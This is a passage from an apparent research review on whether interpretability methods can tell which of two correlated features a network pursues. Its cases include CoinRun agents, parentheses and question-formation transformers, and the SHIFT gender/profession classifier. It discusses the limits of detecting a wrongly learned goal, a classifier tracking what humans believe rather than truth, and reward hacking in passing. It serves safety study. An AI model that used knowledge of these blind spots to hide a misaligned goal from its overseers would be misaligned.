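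| Information used | Random networks left out | Whole training setting left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For networks trained in familiar ways, someone who ignored the internals would have made better predictions than someone who used them. The internals were more useful only when the training setting was new. General statistics that don't measure nesting, such as the largest attention weight, predicted about as well as the hierarchical heads. Although the heads are easier to understand, the predictions didn't depend on understanding them.

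### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). In the training data, the first auxiliary is always the main clause's auxiliary.

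The linear and hierarchical rules turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into different questions. The linear rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while the hierarchical rule produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

These networks had the same design and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All were perfect on training-type sentences. The researchers looked in the first three of the six layers for an attention head that, on at least 80% of such sentences, gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of its attention just before the network began the question.

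Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head. About 76% of those mostly followed the hierarchical rule on new sentences, and about 85% of the networks that followed the rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks (67%) followed the rule. Finding the head therefore raised the probability that a network followed the rule from 67% to 76%, and not finding it lowered the probability to about 40%. Checking for the head gives some evidence of which rule a network follows, but the evidence is far from conclusive for any one network.

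Calling these heads "main auxiliary-detecting" is also a problem. In every training sentence the main auxiliary is the first auxiliary, so "first auxiliary-detecting" would fit the same attention weights equally well. Someone with a single network could easily have chosen that name and predicted the linear rule. The probe that could be called either "coin" or "level end" has the same ambiguity. The only reason to associate these heads with the hierarchical rule is that networks with them tended to follow that rule on new sentences.

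### Predictive patterns that are not causes

An attention pattern can predict which rule a network follows without helping the network follow it. To test whether the patterns helped in the parentheses networks, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all the earlier characters. This ablation removes any attention pattern but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Accuracy on strings like those in training fell by only 0.6% on average, while answers to the test strings often changed substantially. The effects on the two kinds of string correlated at 0.24. A researcher who ran this ablation on training data alone would have wrongly concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

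The effect of ablation on the test strings also depended on the type of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads, which were far more common, do this only when the last character is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other characters. Ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, as expected. But it made networks with sign-matching heads follow the rule more, so these heads had been reducing rule-following even though their presence helped to predict it.

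The researchers got that result by classifying the heads by what they did on the test strings. When they used training-type strings to classify them, ablating either type of head tended to weaken nesting. The results differ partly because a head's role can change between the two kinds of string. No test string ends in a violation, so a sign-matching head should favour the other characters on every test string. But a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on training-type strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings.

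In the English networks, ablating the predictive heads changed performance on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. It seems that either the heads were a by-product of whatever produced the hierarchical rule, or other parts of the network could replace them.

Li and colleagues argue that prediction is worthwhile even without a known cause, and compare their method to genetics studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. This is reasonable, but it makes the choice of networks to study important. If a pattern merely accompanies a rule, there is less reason to expect it to predict that rule in networks with a different design or task.

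### A rule left over from early training

On the test strings, eighteen single-layer networks followed neither the counting rule nor the nesting rule, but accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. That rule would get only about 75% of training-type strings right, because it accepts all the valid ones and about half of the invalid ones. These networks were at least 99% accurate on training-type strings, so they can't have been relying on that rule for them.

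All 18 were trained without weight decay. Many single-layer networks that ended up counting also seemed to judge new strings by their first character for a time during training. Li and colleagues suspect that this heuristic was useful early in training and stayed in the weights after the network learned to suppress it on familiar strings. Weight decay would tend to remove such leftovers.

If they are right, a mechanism with no detectable effect on training behaviour can control a network's behaviour when the inputs change. A researcher choosing between counting and nesting would have been wrong about these networks either way. The CoinRun agent that ran through the end wall is similar.

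### Evidence from weights and whole computations

Researchers can also sort networks into groups by comparing their weights, without interpreting any particular feature. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 100 copies of the language model BERT, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in random seed. A copy that relies on overlapping words may judge that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat".

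For two copies with weights θ_A and θ_B, they built intermediate networks with weights

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

where α runs from 0 to 1. If the intermediate networks make larger errors than the copies at either end, there is a barrier between the two copies. Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line and grouped together copies with low barriers between them.

This produced two clusters. On sentence pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap heuristic, the 12 copies in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% accuracy, compared with 30.1% for the others. On ordinary pairs, the two clusters averaged almost the same, 83.9% and 84.4%. Barriers calculated from the training data alone were also strongly related to accuracy on the difficult pairs.

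So training data can be enough to find the clusters, but identifying which rule each cluster follows requires testing at least one of its members on examples where the rules disagree. The clusters may also reflect something other than the rule the researchers had in mind. In a second task, spotting duplicate questions, the clusters differed more clearly in ordinary performance than on the special test. Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with longer initial training, formed no clear clusters.

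Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, offer a reason to expect such barriers. They argue that if two networks have a barrier on the straight line between them, even after allowing for neurons being in a different order, the networks must rely on different features. They compared image classifiers that recognised the object itself with ones that used a small box whose position indicated the correct class. Straight lines between the two kinds had barriers, though it was easy to find curved paths without them. But they produced the two kinds by training on different images, so this is weaker evidence about networks that learn different features from the same data.

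Another method measures the overall form of a network's computation. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, wanted to know how closely a transformer builds up the meaning of a sentence from its phrases, as a grammatical tree would. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the network's vector for a phrase, such as "red apples", within a sentence.
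2. Record it again while preventing attention to words outside the phrase, and measure the distance between the two vectors. A small distance means that the network processes the phrase almost independently of its context.
3. Search for the way of dividing the sentence into nested phrases that gives the smallest total distance.
4. Subtract this total from the average total for random divisions. The result, averaged over many sentences, is the tree score.

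*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later applied the score to the same question-formation task and to a task that required changing verb tense. Networks of intermediate depth were the most likely to learn the hierarchical rule, often long after their accuracy on familiar sentences had stopped improving. The researchers calculated tree scores from 10,000 training examples for a shallow, an intermediate and a deep design, and the intermediate design scored highest on both tasks. Weight size and attention concentration, which other researchers had linked to this kind of learning, did not distinguish it from the other two.

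This uses only training data, but it identifies a good depth, not the rule that a particular network learned. The trees themselves didn't distinguish success from failure, since even networks that never learned the hierarchical rule had trees close to the correct grammar. A researcher with one network would also need to know what score is high enough.

A more recent result with image classifiers has the same limitation. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) extract the part of a network that recognises each class of object in each of several visual styles. Their score is high if these parts are similar across styles for the same class and differ between classes. Across 48 networks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on unfamiliar styles, versus 0.58 for a standard comparison of activations. It predicts which networks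 will be more accurate, but not which features the less accurate ones use. It also requires images in more than one style, and ordinary CoinRun levels don't vary the coin's position in a comparable way.

### What can someone do with a single agent?

To apply these methods to CoinRun, someone would have to train more agents on the same levels and find out what those agents do when the coin moves. Anyone who can run that test can also run it on the original agent. Even with more agents, they would probably have no coin-seeking ones for comparison.

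Evidence from a population of networks would be more useful if it carried over from tasks where researchers can separate the two features to tasks where they can't. Li and colleagues tested a mild version of this by leaving out whole training settings while keeping the task and the two candidate rules the same. The score for hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73. For English questions, they had to define a new kind of head, and they already knew which rules to look for.

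Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They began with tasks whose internal mechanism was at least partly known. In one, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. They used familiar prompts to locate the activations that carry an intermediate result. They then took those activations from an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with a different currency sign, and inserted them into familiar prompts. If the model's answers changed as the known mechanism implied, they predicted that it would answer the unfamiliar prompt correctly.

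This method gave the best predictions for 8 of the 10 changes the researchers tried. With the new currency sign, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 85.6% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the best score based on the model's own confidence. It did less well when the researchers knew little about the mechanism. More importantly for CoinRun, the method needs the unfamiliar inputs, and having those would make the prediction unnecessary.

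A researcher might instead predict the rule from the network before training. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hermann and Lampinen on pairs of image features that predicted the label equally well. The networks tended to represent the feature that a linear probe could more easily read from their activations before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) tests for a similar tendency when reinforcement learning fine-tunes a pretrained language model. Such tendencies could give a better-informed prior for a single agent. However, comparing how easily a probe can read the coin and the level end requires some images in which they don't coincide.

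A researcher could also try to predict a trained network's behaviour in a new situation from a simplified description of the network, but that description may be less accurate there. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* compared transformers with simplified versions of themselves and found that the simplified versions were generally less faithful to the originals on unfamiliar data. Sometimes they failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes they generalised better than the original. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability.

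The closest test of the single-network question on current language models gave a negative result. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI system to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. In one case, misleading parameter names had caused a model to make a coding error, and the predictor had to judge whether renaming the parameters would prevent it. The predictor always saw the original exchange. In some trials it could also use a tool that read the model's activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

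None of the three tools Karvonen and colleagues tried improved the predictions for either target model or any of the three families of predictor. The comparison was demanding, because the text of an exchange often contains strong clues about what caused a behaviour. They also note that most of the behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated ones might have clearer internal representations. Still, their explanation of the failure applies directly to correlated goals. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. A similar tool could detect representations of a coin, a wall and a plan to move right in a CoinRun agent's activations without showing whether the agent would turn back for the coin.

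## How was a classifier that used gender instead of profession found out?

Researchers have had more success with a small text classifier than with the CoinRun agent. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. With only data of this kind, they found that most of the features it relied on concerned gender. Their method, SHIFT, also removes the unwanted features, which changes how the classifier labels male nurses and female professors.

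### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues made two sets of biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label as well as profession does. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

The classifier is built on Pythia-70M, a small language model already trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each biography and trained a linear layer on the ambiguous set to predict the label from these averages.

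On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. The second figure may suggest that it had learned something about professions, but half of the balanced set consists of male professors and female nurses, where both cues give the same answer. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on that half, and let p be the share of the other half that it classifies by profession. Then

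- profession accuracy = (a + p) / 2
- gender accuracy = (a + 1 − p) / 2

These equations give an a of 99.3% and a p of 24.5%, so the classifier went by gender about three times out of four when gender and profession pointed to different answers.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A neuron, a single number in a language model's activations, rarely has a clear meaning. When Marks and colleagues tried their method on neurons, they could interpret essentially none of them and gave up. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which describe the same activations using a much larger set of features.

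Let x be the activations at one point in the model for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The autoencoder approximates x by

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length 1, called a feature, and b is a constant. The number fᵢ is how active that feature is. The autoencoder calculates fᵢ by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adding a constant and replacing a negative result with zero. In Pythia-70M, x has 512 numbers and each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which only a few are active for any given token.

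Training adjusts the directions, weights and constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which favours describing each x with only a few features. λ sets the balance between them.

Because the autoencoder receives no labels, it can have separate features for nurses and women if the activations for them vary separately, whereas a "nurse" probe and a "woman" probe trained on the ambiguous set would be identical. But in an earlier version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the autoencoder's reconstructions missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. A mechanism in that remainder would have no feature to inspect.

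### Choosing and judging the features

The researchers had autoencoders for 16 points in the model, with about half a million features in total. They wanted to know which ones affected the classifier's answers on the ambiguous set. Let m be the classifier's loss, −log C(y | x), where C(y | x) is now the probability it gives to the correct label y for a biography x. The effect of a feature is

m with the feature set to zero − m with the feature left alone

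If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and removing a feature lowers this to 0.6, the feature's effect is −log 0.6 + log 0.9, or about 0.41. Rerunning the classifier with each feature removed would take too long, so they estimated the effects with integrated gradients, the method that *Understanding RL Vision* applied to CoinRun. They added up each feature's estimated effects over a biography, averaged these totals across biographies and kept the 67 features above a threshold.

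They then examined each of the 67 features by hand, looking at the passages from the Pile that activated it most and the words it made the model more likely to produce. One feature, for example, promoted language associated with women in women's biographies. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, and Marks describes these 55 as apparently associated with gender. From this, they could predict that the classifier would misclassify male nurses without seeing it classify any.

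The judgement wasn't blind, because the people who judged the features had also built the dataset and knew that gender was the proxy. SHIFT doesn't strictly require this knowledge, since the judge only has to decide whether each feature is relevant to the intended task. But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label the same feature differently, and someone who wasn't expecting a gender problem might have sorted the 67 features less accurately.

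### What happened when they removed the features

The researchers removed the 55 features by fixing their activity at zero, then retrained the final linear layer on the ambiguous set. The 2025 version of the paper repeats the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, where they judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender about 50% of the time.

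| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

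After retraining, both classifiers predicted profession as well as classifiers trained on balanced data. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the retraining data, but the classifiers could no longer easily use it because most of the information about gender no longer reached the final layer.

The removal was less precise in Gemma. By the equations above, it lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.6% to 77.5%, so it must have disrupted more than the use of gender. Retraining repaired most of this damage.

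Marks and colleagues also compared the features they chose by hand with features chosen using the balanced set's labels. When they removed the 55 Pythia features with the largest effect on gender accuracy in that set, profession accuracy was again 88.5%. Removing the features chosen by hand gave higher accuracy on the worst of the four groups, 76.0% compared with 62.9%. Removing 55 neurons chosen by their effect on gender accuracy raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped to identify professions.

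### Would the method recognise a classifier that used profession?

Both of these classifiers relied mainly on gender. As with CoinRun, a proper test would also need classifiers that were trained on the same kind of data but relied on profession, the intended feature.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2-2B classifiers for professors and nurses that matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64% of the time. The classifiers therefore followed profession in about 72% of the cases where the two conflicted, compared with about 36% for the Gemma classifier that Marks and colleagues trained. Training settings influenced which cue a classifier used, so knowing the language model and the training data would not have been enough to predict it. With large batches (many examples behind each adjustment), Gemma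 classifiers matched gender less than 55% of the time. A high learning rate made both the preferred cue and the strength of the preference vary.

When Karvonen and colleagues removed features related to profession from their Gemma classifiers, the match with gender rose from 64% to 83%, so SHIFT can move a classifier toward either cue. But they were using SHIFT to compare autoencoders. Their score measures how much the removal changes a classifier, not whether someone could tell from its features which cue it relied on more.

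The number of features of each kind would be a poor guide to how often a classifier uses gender. In Marks and colleagues' work, 93% of the selected Gemma features seemed irrelevant to profession, compared with 82% for Pythia, yet the Gemma classifier used gender less often. A count treats a feature with a large effect the same as one that barely passed the threshold. Adding up the features' estimated effects would be more sensible, though nobody seems to have checked how well the totals predict a classifier's behaviour.

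Karvonen and colleagues also replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given five passages and five promoted words for each feature, it scored how closely the feature related to each concept on a list. After they adjusted its instructions using 60 examples they had labelled, its agreement with their labels was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It tended to miss features related to a concept. Using a model as the judge means SHIFT needs much less human work, but the list already included "gender", so the judge didn't have to discover the proxy.

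A faster method from June 2026 helps build a better classifier but is even less suited to diagnosing an existing one. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the lasso to predict the labels directly from the features in one layer. They remove the important features that a person associates with gender, then retrain. On Gemma-2-9B, this reached 96.9% profession accuracy in 125 seconds, compared with 96.0% in 1,056 seconds for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent interpreting features. However, the lasso fits a new classifier, and its weights describe what that classifier uses. Since the lasso chooses arbitrarily between equally predictive features, it may not choose the ones the original classifier used, so it can't show what the original learned.

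### An unusually easy pair of features

The success with Bias in Bios may be largely due to the task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that much of the classifier's gender bias came from individual words. Of the 55 Pythia features, 10 were in the autoencoder for the embedding layer, which converts each token into numbers before the model considers its context. Removing only those 10 raised profession accuracy to 85.6%, with 72.3% on the worst-performing group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84%, with 58.5% on that group.

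An even simpler approach was to delete pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" from the ambiguous biographies before training. A classifier trained on Pythia's activations for this text reached 93.7%, with no autoencoder at all. (That classifier used an earlier layer. With the layer from the original experiment, the figure was 86.5%.)

Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can reveal it. But these results show that gender was easy to separate from profession. Although the two were perfectly correlated across biographies, the evidence for each was often in different words within a biography, such as "she" and "nurse", just as the coin and the wall occupy different pixels. The critique's conclusion is that this dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A harder test would use features that the language model has to infer from context.

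### The objection about general text

SHIFT used no labelled examples that separated gender from profession, and no extra biographies. It did use the Pile, which surely mentions many male nurses and female professors. When Marks presented the method, one reader objected that it might depend on these cases, because the autoencoders learned their features from general text and people also used general text to interpret them. On this view, the experiment is closer to the relaxed version of Marks's problem, which allows unlabelled inputs on which the classifiers disagree.

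Marks replied that at least the interpretation didn't depend on the Pile. He strongly expects that people could have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone, because anyone reading them would notice that some features are active only on female pronouns. Those readers couldn't strictly rule out that such a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks considers that hypothesis rather crazy. He accepts that similar hypotheses may be harder to dismiss for larger models and subtler behaviour, but sees no fundamental reason why examples that separate the two goals would be necessary.

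This reply is good on how people interpret features but less convincing on where the features come from. Pythia learned from text in which women have all kinds of jobs, so it was useful for it to represent "she" the same way whoever the word refers to. The hypothesis about nurses seems crazy largely because we know this. Training the final layer then selected among features that already existed. A CoinRun agent has no such earlier training. A feature for "a coin beside a wall" would have worked well throughout its training, and the CoinRun experiments don't rule out that such an agent has one.

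An autoencoder's training text also affects which features it finds. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) point out in *Decoding Dark Matter* that general-purpose autoencoders often miss rare concepts. They searched the Pile for text similar to five biographies and trained Pythia's autoencoders further on that text. When they used the new autoencoders to remove gender, accuracy on the worst group was 12.5% higher than with the original ones. They used gender labels from the balanced set to help choose which features to remove, so the improvement doesn't show that a person would have found the problem more easily. A researcher studying a CoinRun agent with only ordinary levels would have no separate body of images to retrieve from.

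### Features that never separate

The earlier two-number network shows what an autoencoder does with features that always occur together. On ordinary levels, the network's activations are (1, 3) near the level end and (0, 0) elsewhere. An autoencoder could describe (1, 3) with two features, one for each number, with activities of 1 and 3, or with a single feature that points along (1, 3), with an activity of √10, or about 3.16. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty on activity is 4λ for the first and about 3.16λ for the second. Training therefore favours the single merged feature, however many features the autoencoder has room for.

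Merging the coin and level-end features would hide which one the network relies on. When they were separate, multiplying each activation by its weight was enough to tell that network's three possible readouts apart. The merged feature contributes w₁ + 3w₂ to the output, which is 1 for all three readouts. A researcher using SHIFT would find one important feature in every network, active at the end of each level, and couldn't tell whether it stood for the coin or the level end.

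Autoencoders can also merge features that sometimes occur separately. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that this happens when an autoencoder has fewer features than the network and some of the network's features are correlated, and traced it to the reconstruction error. Suppose a layer has one number for the coin and one for the wall. Half the frames with a coin have activations of (1, 0), and the other half have (1, 1). If the autoencoder has room for only one feature, a pure coin direction, (1, 0), leaves an average squared error of 0.5 on these frames. The best direction, about (0.85, 0.53), leaves 0.19. The resulting feature would look like a coin detector, but the wall would make up more than a third of its weight.

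Chanin and colleagues think that autoencoders for language models almost certainly meet both conditions, and that the problem is worse in narrower autoencoders. A wider autoencoder should therefore help when features are partially correlated. It would not help in the two-number network, where the merged feature is also the simplest description.

CoinRun probably falls between these examples. The coin and the wall occupy different pixels and don't always appear in the same frame, so an autoencoder trained on ordinary levels might well learn separate features for them. The yellow gem is a harder case because, if no other object in the maze shares its colour or its shape, an autoencoder probably wouldn't learn separate features for "yellow" and "gem-shaped".

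Even with separate features, someone would have to decide which ones were irrelevant. This was fairly easy for the biographies, because gender should have no bearing on whether someone is a nurse. But a CoinRun agent may use walls whichever goal it has, since the end wall on ordinary levels shows that the coin is near. Finding that a wall feature affects the agent's actions therefore wouldn't show that the agent had the wrong goal.

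### When features are as hard to interpret as behaviour

Marks doesn't expect SHIFT in its current form to solve the cases he cares about most. In his example, one classifier tracks truth and another tracks what smart humans believe. He expects that researchers could find the features each classifier depends on but would completely fail to interpret them. A feature for "true" and one for "true according to smart humans" would be active on the same easy statements. They might differ on difficult statements, but nobody could say which feature was right, so interpreting the features would be as hard as the original question about the classifiers.

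People interpret a feature from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. This describes the feature's behaviour, which can be ambiguous in the same way as the behaviour of the whole network. SHIFT worked on the biographies because the features were much easier to understand than the classifier.

One possible approach is to look for something that only the classifier of human opinion would need to compute. In the discussion of Marks's proposal, a participant suggested a feature that estimates how smart the person asking a question is. If this feature affected which answer the classifier gave, not just its phrasing, that would be a warning sign. Marks would like to interpret features by their role in the network's computation, including which earlier features activate them and which later ones they affect. He presents this as a research direction and doesn't yet know how much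 it would help.

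## Can editing activations separate the features without new environments?

In principle, a researcher can separate the coin from the end of the level by editing the network's activations instead of the levels. They run the agent on an ordinary frame and change only the part of the activations that represents the coin. If the agent no longer heads right, that suggests it was relying on the coin.

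Editing activations would be most useful where nobody knows how to change the input. Kumar and colleagues point out that this is true of most concepts researchers want to remove from text classifiers. An author's gender, for example, may influence many small word choices, and nobody could list the changes to the text that would alter the gender it suggests and nothing else.

### Three kinds of edit

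Let h be the activations that one layer computes for an image, and let v be a direction of length 1 that represents the coin. The dot product v·h measures how strongly the coin is present in h. Researchers commonly make three kinds of edit:

- Ablating the direction gives h′ = h − (v·h) v, so v·h′ is zero.
- Adding the direction gives h′ = h + s v, where the researcher chooses the strength s.
- Swapping along the direction gives h′ = h + (v·h* − v·h) v, where h* is the same layer's activations for another image.

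The swap is a narrow form of activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as overwriting some of a network's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. A full patch of the layer would replace h with h*.

All three edits change h only along the coin direction v. If h has no component along v, ablation does nothing, while addition still changes the activations by the same amount. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes ablation as "self-gating" for this reason.

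### The edits on the two-number network

The two-number network described earlier has training activations of (1, 3) near the end of a level and (0, 0) elsewhere. It could have any of three readouts, and the table shows how each responds when a researcher edits (1, 3).

| Edit | Edited activations | Coin readout (1, 0) | Level-end readout (0, 1/3) | Mixed readout (0.1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
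| None | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the first number | (0, 3) | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Remove the second number | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Remove the direction of the smallest-norm probe | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap in all the activations from another training frame | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first number stops the network that responds only to the coin but doesn't affect the one that responds only to the level end. This distinguishes the two networks, as the researcher wants, without a new level. The last two edits stop all three networks because each edit changes both features. The probe mixes the features because it learned from labels that never differ, and a full swap between training frames changes both together.

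Making those edits larger or smaller doesn't help. Every training activation in this network is a multiple of (1, 3), and so are their averages and differences. An edit built from these can only produce c × (1, 3) for some number c, and every readout then gives c, because w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. More generally, two linear readouts that agree on all the training activations also agree on every weighted sum of them. Nonlinear layers may respond differently to such sums, but the difference may be unrelated to the coin.

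The swap doesn't need an unusual image, however. Replacing only the first number in (1, 3) with the one from an ordinary (0, 0) frame gives (0, 3), which separates the readouts. Ordinary frames can therefore supply the values for an edit, as long as the direction and its name come from elsewhere. The name matters because a wrong one can reverse the conclusion. A lasso probe uses only the second number, so removing its direction separates the networks, but a researcher who had called it the "coin" probe would mistake each agent for the other.

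### Where a separating direction could come from

In a convolutional network, each channel is a grid, and an activation at one place in the grid depends mostly on pixels near the corresponding place in the image. A researcher could therefore take a training frame and remove the activations around the coin without knowing which direction represents coins.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that an agent can store information in place like this. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on an 8-by-8 board. Its layers also have 8-by-8 grids, with 32 numbers per square. Bush, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary levels to predict how the agent would next step onto each square and which way it would next push a box off it. Probes that read only one square's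 numbers did almost as well as probes that also read the eight surrounding squares. They could also steer the agent into following different plans by changing these representations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports something similar in a Sokoban network, where a high activation at a location means that a box there will go in a particular direction.

Position is less useful in CoinRun because an activation in a middle layer can depend on both the coin and the nearby wall. It does not help separate the yellow gem's colour from its shape.

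Language models have another source of directions, because they learned from text in which most things occur both together and apart. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, which can be single words, and adds it to the activations on other text. It reports that most of its example pairs took less than ten minutes to find. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averages such differences over hundreds of pairs, which reduces random noise but keeps anything that differs consistently. The pairs therefore still have to vary one feature without the other. Such pairs are easy to write in English, since a sentence can mention a coin without a wall. An agent trained from scratch on CoinRun lacks this source of directions because it has seen only CoinRun.

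Sparse autoencoders merge features that always occur together, but the coin and the wall are only partly correlated across frames. In small artificial examples, Chanin and colleagues found that an autoencoder with room for every feature learned two partly correlated features correctly. But either feature could appear without the other in those examples, whereas in CoinRun a few frames contain only a coin and hardly any contain only a wall.

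This one-sided pattern can cause feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues trace to the penalty on activity. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) for a coin alone and (1, 1) for a coin and a wall. Describing (1, 1) with separate coin and wall features takes 2 units of activity, while a merged feature takes √2, about 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn one feature that is active when the coin appears alone and another that covers both objects. Removing the first, which looks like the coin feature, would change nothing at the end of the level, because it is inactive there. Removing the second would remove both the coin and the wall.

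Even with a good set of features, the researcher must still choose which one to edit. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) trains an autoencoder on the activations of a robot control policy, then uses behaviour probes to select the features. This method requires labels that differ between the behaviours of interest, but the labels for the coin and the level end are always the same.

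The most reliable source is a pair of inputs made by hand. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) motivates the one-direction swap with two prompts that differ in only one feature. Painting the coin out of a frame from the end of a level would change the two-number network's activations from (1, 3) to (0, 3), and the difference is exactly the coin direction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in networks, notes that the choice of altered input largely determines what such an experiment tests.

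But a frame with one feature painted out already distinguishes the two goals, so a researcher could show it to the agent and see what it does. Editing activations is still useful if a direction found from a few altered images works on thousands of ordinary ones, or if altering an image is much easier than building a level that the agent can play. It doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know which feature to paint out.

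### A maze network drawn to cheese and corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt to edit an agent's goals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, and chose a version whose training mazes had the cheese on a random free square in the top-right 5-by-5 region. The correlation was looser than in CoinRun because reaching the corner usually brought the mouse near the cheese, but not onto it.

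When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the corner. Mini and colleagues tested the mouse in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the two places diverged and the cheese was outside its training region, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the fork in the route to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even when the number of steps was the same, so seeing cheese nearby seems to attract the mouse.

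To find where the network represented the cheese, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each with a 16-by-16 grid of activations. They placed the cheese at different spots in the same maze and looked for channels whose positive activations moved with it. They found 11 by eye. This step used mazes with the cheese moved outside its training region, so it doesn't show that someone with only training mazes would have found the same channels.

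Someone might have managed it, since the cheese moved around a little in training. But the 5-by-5 region covers only about three by three cells of a channel's grid, and training mazes couldn't show whether a channel would follow the cheese any farther. The task would be harder still for a network trained with the cheese always in the corner square, the closest match to CoinRun. That network did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region.

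Mini and colleagues tested the 11 channels by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore affect the mouse's moves mainly by carrying the cheese's location, though they seem to carry some other information too.

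They then redirected the mouse by changing one activation out of 32,768. They set a single point in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for every square:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

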